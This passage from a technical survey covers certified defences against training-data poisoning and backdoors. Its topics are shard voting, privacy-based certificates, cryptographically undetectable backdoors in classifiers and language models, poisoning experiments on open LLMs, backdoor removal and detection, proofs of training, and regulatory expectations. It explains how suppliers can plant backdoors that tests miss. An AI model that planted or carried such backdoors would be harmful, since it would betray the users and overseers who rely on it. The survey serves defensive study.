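where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the proven votes for the winner and the runner-up, $N_3$ is the number of models without a proof, and $t$ settles ties as before. In the earlier example, 250 base models voted 150, 60 and 40, and the plain vote had a radius of 45. Suppose the verifier fails on 20 of the models behind the winner, 10 behind the runner-up and 10 behind the third class. Then $N_1 = 130$, $N_2 = 50$ and $N_3 = 40$, and the radius falls to 20. If the numerator is negative, the system has no guarantee even with clean training data.

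The proof is deterministic, so the developer can use the same models for any number of predictions. The poisoned examples can have any content, and only the trigger has a size limit. For one-pixel triggers on MNIST, PECAN with 3,000 shards certified more than BagFlip at every budget. With 600 shards, it did so for budgets up to 0.23% of the training set, or about 140 changed images. Computing the certificates took seconds. Zhang and colleagues report BagFlip's preparation time here as eight hours, four times the figure in their earlier paper.

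They also tested PECAN against real backdoors. It declined to answer whenever it couldn't certify the prediction at the budget they had set.

| | Two classes of CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 8 × 8-pixel patch | 4 × 4-pixel patches | 3 altered features |
| Share of training data poisoned | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Attack success without a defence | 95.5% | 84.9% | 67.2% |
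| Attack success with PECAN | 0.9% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Clean inputs classified correctly without a defence | 89.7% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| Clean inputs classified correctly with PECAN | 69.6% | 74.9% | 42.4% |
| Clean inputs that PECAN declined to classify | 24.0% | 20.3% | 56.4% |

PECAN's attack rates are low in large part because it often declines to classify. On the malware task, it declined on 68% of the files with a trigger and more than half of the clean ones. When the researchers made it classify every file, the attack succeeded in 25% of cases, compared with 29% for the best uncertified defence they tried. On MNIST, the best setting of the verifier made PECAN identical to the plain vote, so the verifier did not contribute to the MNIST results.

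For the patches, the researchers used a different verifier, designed for a contiguous patch anywhere in the image. Two traffic cones in a road photo are more like such a patch than like scattered altered pixels, so this version is more promising for a lane detector. However, speed is a serious obstacle. Certifying one small photo took 42 minutes with a stronger general-purpose verifier and 100 larger networks.

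### Adding up the noise in training and in the input

Each smoothing method needs its own proof, and a proof for noisy training combined with noisy inputs is hard to derive from scratch. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a general method for deriving such proofs using differential privacy. A random procedure satisfies the privacy definition for many pairs $(\varepsilon, \delta)$, so a single pair describes it only roughly. Its privacy profile $\delta(\varepsilon)$ gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$, including negative $\varepsilon$. Existing privacy software can combine the profiles of several procedures into one, so a developer can analyse the training noise and the input noise separately.

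Let $p_1$ be a lower bound on the winner's probability and $p_2$ an upper bound on the runner-up's, both without an attack. The prediction is safe if

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) > 1$$

The term with $p_1$ is the winner's lowest possible probability under attack. The term with $p_2$ is the lowest probability that the system picks something other than the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner stays ahead. In the example at the start of this section, both terms are 0.63 after four changed records, for a sum of 1.26. After five, both are 0.39, for a sum of 0.78, so the condition gives the same radius of 4. If the attacker can both add and remove examples, the developer checks every split of the budget between additions and removals, which means $R + 1$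 checks for a budget of $R$.

The recipe also works for a vote over $N$ shards with noise on the input. If $\delta_b(\varepsilon)$ is the profile of the input noise alone, the combined profile is

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon)$$

A randomly chosen base model comes from a poisoned shard with probability at most $R/N$, and in that case it has no protection. Otherwise, the input noise protects it as usual. Suppose 250 base models give the same answer to noisy copies of a frame 95% of the time. The radius is then 112 without a trigger and 67 with a trigger whose length equals the standard deviation of the noise.

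With DP-SGD, the noise per step is large compared with the effect of any one example, and the researchers found that a simple approximation is then close to the full calculation. It implies a radius of about

$$R \approx \frac{\sigma}{\gamma\sqrt{T}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise relative to the clipping length, $\gamma$ the share of the data in each batch, $T$ the number of training steps, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.64$. Their main experiments used $\sigma = 3$, batches of 128 and eight passes through the data. For a prediction with a 95% majority, that works out at 34 added or removed images on CIFAR-10 and 37 on MNIST. With fifteen passes, the figure for CIFAR-10 would be 25, because every extra step gives the poison another chance to act.

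On both datasets, the new analysis certified more than an earlier analysis of the same training method. The researchers also found an error in the earlier proof, which had been in print for about three years. The proof assumed that changing $r$ examples could move the sum of gradients no further than changing one, when the movement can be $r$ times as large.

The combined certificates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 cover real joint attacks, which the researchers say RAB's definition of robustness does not. But the triggers are tiny. In one set of MNIST tests, the trigger's length was 0.2, equivalent to changing one pixel by a fifth of its range. By the same measure, two cones that cover 400 pixels of a road photo and change each by half its range have a length of 10. All the models also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A certificate for text classifiers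 by He and colleagues likewise uses noise on both the fine-tuning data and the test text.

### Cleaning the training images

Training on noisy images lowers a model's accuracy. Hong and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every training image, then remove it before training with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. An attacker's invisible alterations tend to disappear along with the noise. The developer can then train in any way, including starting from an already trained model, because the proof depends only on the noise.

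A certificate still takes many repetitions, each with fresh noise and a newly trained model. The researchers trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models at 15 seconds each, which took 1.7 days on one graphics processor. Accuracy ranged from 92% with the least noise to 58% with the most. The certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ is the winner's probability. This radius limits the attacker's combined changes to all the images. With the strongest noise, $\sigma = 1$, and 10,000 models in complete agreement, it would be about 3.2. The attacks in their tests changed each altered image by 3.5 to 6.5, which alone exceeds that radius, and could alter 500 images.

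Without a certificate, the developer needs only one cleaning and as little as one training run. This worked well when the developer fine-tuned an existing model. The success rate of one attack fell from 100% to between 0% and 4%, and accuracy barely changed. Models trained from scratch were harder to protect. With light cleaning, the success rate of the strongest attack fell only from 71% to 54% in one version of the test. With more noise it fell to 10%, but accuracy dropped from 92% to 72%.

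The method suits a developer who trusts the labels but worries about subtle changes to the images. Its proof doesn't cover wrong labels or test inputs that carry a trigger, although cleaning did weaken some backdoors in practice. The proof also doesn't cover Han and colleagues' shrinking-image attack if the images are shrunk before they are cleaned.

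## When the supplier of the model is not trusted

Every certificate so far assumes that the defender ran the training. Many organisations instead buy or download a model, and its supplier may have tampered with the data, the training program or the finished parameters. They can test the model before using it, but cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model no practical test can reveal the tampering.

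### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The model does well on the bank's own test data, but the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

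Whether the bank could find out depends on computational indistinguishability, which can be defined by a game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give the tester an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, and the tester examines the model and guesses which it is. Blind guessing is right half the time. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if no tester can do noticeably better than that in a feasible amount of time (formally, time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size). The models may still differ, and a tester with unlimited time might find the difference, just as anyone can open a combination lock by trying every combination.

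Proofs of this kind show how to convert any working test for the backdoor into a fast solution to a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. If somebody found a fast solution to that problem, the proof would no longer guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, a supplier can backdoor any model so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. This requires only a secure digital signature scheme. The backdoored model must also be practically as accurate as the original, because otherwise ordinary test data would reveal a difference.

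The other result covers testers who can read every parameter and all the training data. It holds only for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, which pass the input through a layer of randomly chosen functions, and random networks with one hidden layer. The supplier runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Publishing those numbers doesn't help the tester, because they still look random. A spectral filter, for example, could detect the tampering only if it could also solve a hard problem about lattices or random graphs.

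These results also limit what a robustness test can show. A supplier could deliver a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a perfectly robust one, even though a tiny change to any input would flip its answer.

The buyer might try to disable a backdoor without looking for it. They could train the model for a while longer, but the signature-based backdoors can survive that. They could also add random noise to every input, as in randomised smoothing, but this works only if they know a limit on how much the supplier will alter an input. A supplier who knows how much noise to expect can plan larger alterations.

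### How far the proofs reach into deep networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that backdoors in some deep networks can be undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. The networks must meet three conditions. The first layer compresses the $n$ input values into a smaller number $m$ of values, using random weights that training never changes. The remaining layers can neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs by too much. The network's inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the pixel values of an ordinary image file.

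For such networks, no test of any kind can separate backdoored models from honest ones with an advantage of more than about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million pixel values to 100 numbers, this is 0.01, so a tester with unlimited computing power would guess right at most about 50.5% of the time. If it compresses them to only 10,000 numbers, the bound is 0.1, and the tester might be right 55% of the time.

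Unlike the backdoor in the bank's model, this one lets the supplier change any input a great deal while barely changing the output, which could cause false or missed matches in a security system. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, so even a tester with unlimited computing power finds nothing suspicious. The supplier's advantage is knowing where the pairs are, and the claim that nobody else can feasibly find them still rests on cryptographic assumptions. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features gave its owner no such advantage, because somebody without the key could efficiently find alterations at least as harmful.

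*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies models closer to those that people download, namely pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. It considers a tester who can read all the parameters but has limited computing power. Its proof of undetectability assumes that Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly too much in one hidden direction, is hard.

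A pretrained model has one fixed set of parameters, so there is no natural range of clean models to compare it with. The researchers created a range by adding random noise to the parameters. They proved that distinguishing the backdoored model from these noisy versions is at least as hard as Sparse PCA. If the original classifier makes its decisions by a wide enough margin, the noise changes none of its answers, so the noisy versions count as clean. A buyer who has the original parameters could still see that the backdoored model's parameters differ from them.

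In tests on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is blind guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. That drop is hard to reconcile with the theory. If the noise changed no answers and no efficient test could detect the backdoor, accuracy should have stayed the same, because measuring accuracy is itself an efficient test. At least one of those two conditions probably holds only roughly for networks of this size. The backdoor is still a practical threat, because a buyer who never sees the original model doesn't know how accurate it should be.

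For language models, the theory is much further from practice. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers any training method, as long as the supplier then obfuscates the model with a cryptographic procedure that scrambles its workings without changing its behaviour. The result also requires honest suppliers to obfuscate their models, and the procedure is far too slow for real use. The extension to language models needs a further assumption about hiding messages in text. A buyer can avoid this kind of backdoor by refusing obfuscated models.

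None of these proofs applies to a language model trained and released in the usual way. Syros and colleagues built a poisoned coding model without any cryptography, and ordinary benchmarks did not detect the poisoning, but nobody has proved that a better test would miss it.

### An attacker who controls only the data

An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less freedom than a supplier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't install a trigger rule that is easy to plant but infeasible to recover.

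Let $V$ be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The attacker uses $V$ to label examples, pairing triggers with the malicious response and other inputs with a normal one. If the attack works, the trained model gives the malicious response to new triggers and to little else, so whether it gives that response to an input $x$ is a good predictor of whether $x$ is a trigger. The training procedure has therefore learned $V$ from labelled examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to obtain a copy of the rule.

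Suppose the backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires by mistake on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. If a share $p$ of all inputs are triggers, the copy is wrong on at most

$$\varepsilon_1\, p + \varepsilon_0\,(1-p)$$

of them. With a 5% failure rate, a 2% false alarm rate and equal numbers of both kinds of input, that is 3.5%.

A rule that is too hard to learn can't enter the model this way, because training would have to learn it. Hiding a secret key doesn't help the attacker either. If the key arrives with the input, the defender can read it. If it is in the parameters, it must have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

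The proof requires that the rule affects training only through the labels. It doesn't cover an attacker who also tailors the poisoned inputs to a secret key, picks the random numbers or edits the parameters. The undetectable backdoors described above all involve picking the random numbers or editing the parameters, so they don't contradict the proof.

Kaneko tested the claim on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and recovering its weights is a version of a cryptography problem. The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples. Each cell below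 gives the range across the four models, and 50% is chance.

| Poisoned triggers | Easy rule, attacker's accuracy | Easy rule, defender's accuracy | Hard rule, attacker's accuracy | Hard rule, defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

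With the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their own training examples, but they had memorised them and did no better than chance on new lists. Three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, had results similar to those for the easy rule. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

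### Where the labelled triggers would come from

The defender in these experiments received thousands of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko states that the theorem compares recovering a rule with installing it once such examples are available, and leaves open whether a defender can get them.

In one experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of $k$ chosen strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. The defender produced its own labels by running Piccolo, an existing program that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers, and checking whether the model gave the malicious response to each candidate. With one or two strings, this worked as well as being given correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

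That is encouraging for simple triggers, but the search was much easier because the defender already knew the malicious response, a fixed phrase, and could look for inputs that would produce it. A buyer of a coding model doesn't know whether to look for a deleted file, a leaked password or a subtle bug.

Without such a search, the buyer has to wait for triggers to appear in requests. If one request in a million contains the trigger, collecting 250 examples takes about 250 million requests, and by then the attack has succeeded 250 times. A developer who kept the poisoned training data already has the triggers, but they are not marked, and a developer who could pick them out could delete them and retrain instead. The result is probably most useful after an incident, when investigators have some real triggers and want to block the rest.

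### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to remove a model's backdoor without knowing anything about the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The approach builds on a technique from the 1980s for repairing faulty programs.

Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by $n$. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the user doesn't ask for $x + y$ directly, but draws a random number $u$ and computes

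$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

with three calls to $P$. With $n = 100$, take $27 + 58$ and suppose $u$ is 64. The first call gives $27 + 64 = 91$. The second gives $58 - 64 = -6$, which is 94 modulo 100. The third gives $91 + 94 = 185$, which is 85 modulo 100, the right answer.

Each call is on a random-looking input, so each is right about 85% of the time, and all three are right about $0.85^3 = 61\%$ of the time, which is worse than calling $P$ once. But the user can repeat the calculation with fresh random numbers and take the majority answer, which is wrong about 1% of the time after 101 repetitions and less than once in a million after 501. The user never learns which inputs $P$ gets wrong. An attacker who rigged the answer to $27 + 58$ gains almost nothing, because the calculation calls $P$ on those two numbers only when $u$ happens to be 0 or 58.

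The same idea can work on a suspect model. The buyer runs it on random inputs that are related to the real one in a known way, and works out the real answer from the outputs. A backdoor can affect only a small share of random inputs without lowering the model's accuracy, which the buyer can easily check with some labelled data. The buyer needs no other information about the model. However, the function that the model is supposed to compute must have some structure that links its answers to one another, as addition does.

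### Which true functions allow removal

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that removal works for three classes of true function, in each case with inputs spread evenly over their range.

| True function | What the buyer gets | Saving over training a new model | Accuracy that the suspect model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear in $n$ numbers | One clean answer at a time | No labelled examples, where training needs at least on the order of $n$ | On most inputs, errors $20n$ times smaller than the buyer will accept |
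| Nearly a polynomial of degree $d$ | One clean answer at a time | No labelled examples, where training needs a number that grows like a power of $n$ | Errors smaller by a factor on the order of $(nd^2)^d$ |
| Nearly Fourier-heavy, with yes-or-no inputs | A whole clean model | For some functions, much less computing time | Wrong on at most a share $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs |

For linear functions, the method picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the real input. Each point on its own is evenly distributed, so the backdoor is unlikely to affect either. The method draws a line through the model's answers at these points and extends it to estimate the answer at the real input. It repeats this with other points and takes the median of the estimates.

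This method, called local removal, produces the answer that a clean model would give to one input, without producing the clean model. It takes less computation because a linear function of 10,000 pixels has 10,000 weights to recover, while a single answer only requires fitting a line in one dimension, however many pixels there are. But the random points are usually far from the real input, so small errors at those points become large errors in the answer. With 10,000 pixels, the errors can grow by a factor of 200,000. If the true labels contain only non-malicious noise, a refined version that also uses some labelled examples reduces the growth a little, to about $n^{0.9}$.

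A Fourier-heavy function, such as a decision tree of limited depth, is a sum of a few simple patterns in the inputs, each with a weight of at least $\tau$. A backdoor that rarely changes the output can't change any weight much, so every pattern in the true function still has a substantial weight in the suspect model. The buyer uses the suspect model only to list the patterns, then builds a new model by estimating their weights from trusted labelled data. Such a backdoor doesn't change the list, so the new model doesn't depend on it.

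The accuracy requirements are strict here too. For trees whose depth is about the logarithm of the number of input variables, $n$, the value of $\tau$ is $2/n$. With 100 variables, the suspect model must be wrong on fewer than three inputs in a million. A lane detector's true function fits none of these classes, and road photos aren't spread evenly over all possible images.

No method of this kind can work for every distribution of data. Removal is only worthwhile if it takes less than training a new model, and the one thing that a buyer has beyond ordinary training data is the chance to question the suspect model. Suppose that model is honest and perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a proof by Feldman from 2009 that even then, questions don't help a method that has to work for every distribution. The learner can collect a large random sample, treat it as the whole world and look up the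 answer to any question there. The intuition is simplest for labels with no pattern at all, where a thousand answers reveal nothing about the next one. (A method that also reads the model's parameters might escape this limit.)

### When a defender can spot the trigger in use

The buyer could also check each input as it arrives and refuse those that look like triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger and differs from the honest function on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored one with its trigger, and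 has to tell which.

If computing power is unlimited, the outcome depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

The winning strategy resembles the vote over shards. The defender draws many small samples of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, trains a new function on each sample and takes a vote among the new functions on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender flags the input. Suppose the backdoor changes one answer in a million, $d$ is 1,000 and each sample has 200,000 inputs. Then at least 80% of the samples contain no changed answer, and with enough votes the defender is right about 98.5% of the time. If $d$ is a million, the same calculation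 gives no guarantee. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so this theorem protects them only against the rarest triggers.

The best strategy takes exponential time in general, but any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn also has an efficient defence. Decision trees have an even faster one if inputs are spread evenly. Only about one input in a million reaches the end of a branch of 20 yes-or-no questions, so a backdoor that changes very few answers has to involve a long branch, and the defender only needs to check the length of the path an input takes. If the class includes all programs of moderate size, an attacker can hide a program's workings, and under cryptographic assumptions no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing.

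The two approaches make almost opposite assumptions:

| | Removal without detection | Spotting the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the true function | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input under attack | The attacker | Chance |
| What the defender sees | The model's answers | The whole model |
| What the defender gets | A trustworthy answer | An alarm |

Christiano and colleagues' results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could make the honest and backdoored functions mirror images of each other, and no defence would work. This is a serious limitation for the car maker, because Han and colleagues deliberately chose the two traffic cones as their trigger.

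Christiano and colleagues add that the trigger in their hardest case would be easy to find with the secret used to build it. They suggest studying defenders who know more about how a model was produced. A buyer can try to get that knowledge by demanding evidence of the training.

### Proving that the agreed training took place

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the data and the parameters without revealing them. The supplier then proves that running the agreed algorithm on that data produces those parameters. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers a popular method based on decision trees, sets out three requirements for such a proof: an honest supplier can always produce one, a supplier without suitable data can't, and the buyer learns nothing else about the data or the model.

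These proofs require a lot of computation because they have to cover every calculation in every training step. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training is long and often random, and that each step depends on the one before. Early proofs handled only very simple models. Kaizen, a later system, can handle VGG-11, a standard image network, but *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes for each training step. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days to prove.

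Proving training takes less computation if most of the model stays fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves only the training of a small set of added parameters. Each step took about 17 seconds to prove in one set-up and 31 seconds in another, so 10,000 steps would take 47 or 87 hours. A laptop checked the final proof in less than a fifth of a second.

Liang and colleagues handled models of up to 13 billion parameters by leaving out the training. The supplier commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the supplier proves what score the model gets on them. Because the auditor chooses last, the supplier can't tune the model to the test. Proving the main operations on texts of 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. The method helps against a supplier who exaggerates a model's abilities,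 but it does little against a backdoor, because a backdoored model gets a good score on any text without the trigger.

A less demanding way to check the training is to repeat small parts of it. In Liu and Sharma's (2026) *Training Witnesses*, the supplier's computer records a fingerprint of the model, the data and the training program's internal state at every step, and the system replays randomly chosen steps to see whether they match the record. For a model of 2 billion parameters, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory than ordinary training. Anyone with the record can check whether a particular text was in the training data. A poisoner would add undeclared data, and Liu and Sharma observe that some earlier methods, which look for statistical traces of the declared data in the model, are poor at detecting such additions.

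If the system replays each step with probability $p$, a supplier who falsifies $k$ steps and records them consistently escapes with a probability of roughly

$$(1-p)^k$$

At $p = 1\%$, someone who falsifies 500 steps escapes detection less than 1% of the time, but someone who falsifies a single step escapes 99% of the time. Liu and Sharma mainly want to stop researchers from secretly training on test questions, but a buyer who fears one decisive edit to the parameters would need a much higher replay rate. The fast version also assumes that the supplier can't forge or modify a scrambled program running on the supplier's own computer. Replacing that program with a full cryptographic proof would remove the assumption but slow the system.

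### What a proof of training leaves uncovered

A valid proof shows that the supplier used the committed data, but that data may be poisoned. The proof also does not check the starting parameters. A proof of fine-tuning alone therefore leaves a backdoor in the original model undetected, such as those in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained.

The random numbers used in training need separate safeguards. In Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 backdoors for random Fourier features, and in Bogdanov and colleagues' deep networks, the supplier departs from the agreed procedure only in choosing these numbers, so the backdoored model would pass a proof-based check that accepts the supplier's random numbers. The buyer can supply the numbers, demand proof that they were drawn correctly, or have several independent servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. Goldwasser and colleagues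 note that this approach suits a supplier who only rents out computing power. If the buyer also relies on the supplier to design the training, there is no agreed procedure to check against.

After delivery, the buyer still has to check that the running system uses the model that the proof covers. If the supplier also hosts the model, this requires a further proof for each answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) treats such proofs as a separate class because they show which model produced an output, but not how that model was trained.

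Combined with the methods of earlier sections, a proof of training can limit a dishonest supplier to poisoning data. For instance, a supplier can prove that every training step clipped the gradients and added the promised noise. The certificates based on differential privacy then apply even though someone else trained the model. Liang and colleagues put the time for such a proof at around 100 hours even for CIFAR-10. A certificate that needs 1,000 models would therefore take 100,000 hours of proving, or more than 11 years on one machine.

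The car maker with 25 annotation firms needs only three models. If it outsources their training, it can supply the photos, code and random seeds, and insist on deterministic training. It can then repeat the three runs on its own computers and compare the resulting parameters with the supplier's. This would probably take far less computing than any proof of full training. Proofs become worthwhile when the buyer can't afford to repeat the training or the supplier won't reveal the data. Both are usually true for large language models.

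## Accepting a defence for a safety-critical system

Suppose the car maker has sorted its 25 annotation firms into three shards, trained a model on each and checked that the training is deterministic. It still has to decide whether the guarantee is good enough for public roads and justify that decision to a regulator. Regulators in several sectors now expect developers to deal with poisoning, but none of the rules and guidance below calls for a mathematical proof.

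### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act places strict duties on high-risk systems, such as those whose failure could endanger health or safety. *Article 15*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs or performance. Safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pretrained components. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article doesn't specify a poisoning budget or a test, so a provider could rely on certificates, access controls and filters, or both.

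The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Cars and aircraft come under their own sectors' laws, but the Omnibus requires aviation rule-makers to take the Act's requirements into account. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, covers the same attacks as Article 15.

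Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks applicants to identify security risks that affect safety, including poisoning, document how they will reduce them, and verify that the measures work. Its example of verification for poisoning is STRIP, which blends other images into an input and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant, but offers no provable guarantee. EASA acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection works in all cases, so it wants systems that fail safely under unforeseen attacks. It also said it would not at first accept machine learning in airborne components at the two highest assurance levels.

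EASA has since proposed detailed specifications and a third issue of the concept paper. In a paper for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they protected their training data and how they detect cyber threats after deployment. The standards body EUROCAE aims to publish its standard for machine learning in aircraft systems by the end of 2026.

For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) describes properties that a maker can use to argue that a system poses no unreasonable risk. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example for an object detector. New UN rules on automated driving require audited safety management throughout a system's life, according to UN News (2026). The proposal for one of these rules also calls for virtual, track and road tests, monitoring after release,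 and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

In the United States, the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends what companies should document before marketing a device. The security firm Blue Goat Cyber reports that an FDA draft from January 2025 lists poisoning among seven examples of AI risks that cyber threats can affect. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a dramatic increase in FDA questions about topics such as data poisoning, even for products whose only connection is a USB port.

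### Why a certified radius is not a failure rate

Safety engineers often set a target for a component, such as one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of driving. A certified radius can't be converted into such a rate. Let $A$ be the case in which the attack stays within the threat model and every assumption of the proof holds. Then, for one hour of driving,

$$P(\text{dangerous failure}) \le P(\text{dangerous failure} \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)$$

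The certificate helps with the first term but doesn't give its value. At 30 frames a second, the lane camera produces 108,000 frames an hour. If certified accuracy is 90%, the proof doesn't guarantee a correct answer on about 10,800 of them. Most of those answers are probably right, and one wrong answer rarely sends a car off the road, but neither point follows from the certificate. The roads where people drive may also differ from those in the test set.

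Past failures are little help in estimating the second term. Bearings wear out at much the same rate whatever people know about the system, but an attacker who learns that it tolerates one hostile firm can set up a second. Poisoning also affects every car that runs the model, so a 1% chance that two firms colluded means a 1% chance that the whole fleet swerves at the same two cones, rather than a fault in one car in a hundred.

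Where a safety assessment needs figures, EASA wants applicants to derive conservative failure probabilities from the model's performance metrics. It acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult. It also warns that one of the error measures it suggests is only an average, which a backdoor would barely change.

In a safety case, the certificate can therefore support a limited claim about poisoning. The car maker needs other evidence for the failure rate, such as road tests and monitoring.

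### Checking the assumptions in a running pipeline

A certificate looks the same whether or not its assumptions hold, so the car maker has to check them separately. NIST recommends access controls, data validation and "provenance and integrity attestation", meaning evidence showing where data came from and that nobody has altered them. NIST doesn't match these measures to the assumptions of particular certificates, but the car maker can work out what to check from the proofs.

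Each annotation firm can sign its deliveries with a digital code that only the firm's secret key can produce and anyone can verify. The signature shows who sent the photos and that nobody has changed them since, but a dishonest firm can still sign photos it has tampered with. Without signatures, an intruder in the car maker's storage could alter photos from all 25 firms, and the attack would exceed a budget of one firm. With signatures, the car maker can detect such changes, provided that it checks the signatures just before training and that they cover the photos themselves. NIST points out that many large data collections are lists of links to files on other servers. A signature on the list would still match after somebody had replaced the files. Signatures also don't stop the shrinking-image trick, so inspectors should look at the shrunken photos that the model receives.

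Removing duplicates, a routine step, can break a vote over shards. Suppose a hostile firm submits near-copies of 500 photos from other firms, with wrong labels. A program that searches the whole dataset and keeps one photo from each pair may delete the originals, in which case the hostile firm has changed all three shards. Removing duplicates within each shard avoids this. To find hidden links like this, the car maker can plant near-copies in one firm's data, run every step up to training, and compare the three shards' fingerprints with those from before to check that only that firm's shard has changed.

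Collusion between firms is harder to detect because it leaves the certificate and the signatures intact. One sign is that two firms make the same mistakes, so the car maker can send the same 1,000 photos to several firms and compare their errors. If two firms each mislabel 2% of photos independently, both will be wrong on fewer than one photo in 1,000 on average, so ten shared mistakes would be suspicious. Ambiguous photos mislead honest firms too, so the fairest test is whether a pair shares more mistakes than other pairs do. A careful attacker would label the test photos correctly, so company records may reveal more. The car maker can guard against collusion without proving it by putting any firms it suspects of being linked into the same shard. The certificate then covers them even if they are working together.

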